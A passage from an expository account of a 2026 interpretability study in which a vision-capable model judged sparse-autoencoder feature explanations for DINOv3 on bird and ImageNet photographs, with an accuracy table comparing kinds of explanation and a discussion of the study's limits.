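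*From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human participants with GPT-5.6-Terra, an OpenAI model that can process images. The model received an explanation of a sparse-autoencoder feature and chose which of two new photographs activated the feature more. For each combination of dataset and image network, the researchers tested 1,000 features with five pairs of photographs each. The two photographs in a pair were similar overall, but one activated the feature less than 15% as strongly as the other.

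The explanations did not include images from activation maximisation. They consisted of text, photographs and edited images. To make an edited image, the researchers strengthened or weakened the feature inside the network and used a trained decoder to turn the altered activations back into a picture. The table gives the accuracy for features of DINOv3 on a dataset of North American birds (NABirds) and on ImageNet, where guessing would give 50%:

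| Explanation | NABirds | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Text description of the most activating photographs | 62.8% | 74.1% |
| Most activating photographs | 66.3% | 74.7% |
| The same, with edited images | 68.2% | 71.4% |
| Most and least activating photographs | 73.0% | 76.9% |
| The same, with edited images | 74.8% | 76.2% |

On the bird photographs, adding weakly activating examples helped much more than adding edited images. Several participants in Borowski and colleagues' experiments had also said that the weakly activating images were important to their decisions. An explanation of a unit that uses optimised images could therefore include images that minimise its activation as well as images that maximise it.

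When the researchers added edited images to both kinds of photograph, accuracy rose in seven of eight combinations of dataset and network, but by less than two points in each. In one case, judging from the photographs, a feature seemed to represent pale tail feathers, though it could also have represented the tail's position or birds in flight. Strengthening the feature turned the tail white, which left fewer possibilities. But when Gu and colleagues fed edited images back into the network, features of this kind had changed in the intended direction only 64% of the time.

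The comparison also lacks a condition with no explanation. In the 2021 experiment with covered photographs, people were 60% accurate without references, so part of GPT-5.6-Terra's above-chance accuracy could come from general knowledge about which details of a photograph tend to matter.

In a smaller test with 200 of the bird features, GPT-5.6-Terra wrote a one-sentence description for each feature from the photographs and edited images, then made its choices from that sentence alone. It was right 67.1% of the time, compared with 72.9% when it chose from the images directly. The sentences evidently left out some of the information about the features that the images contained.
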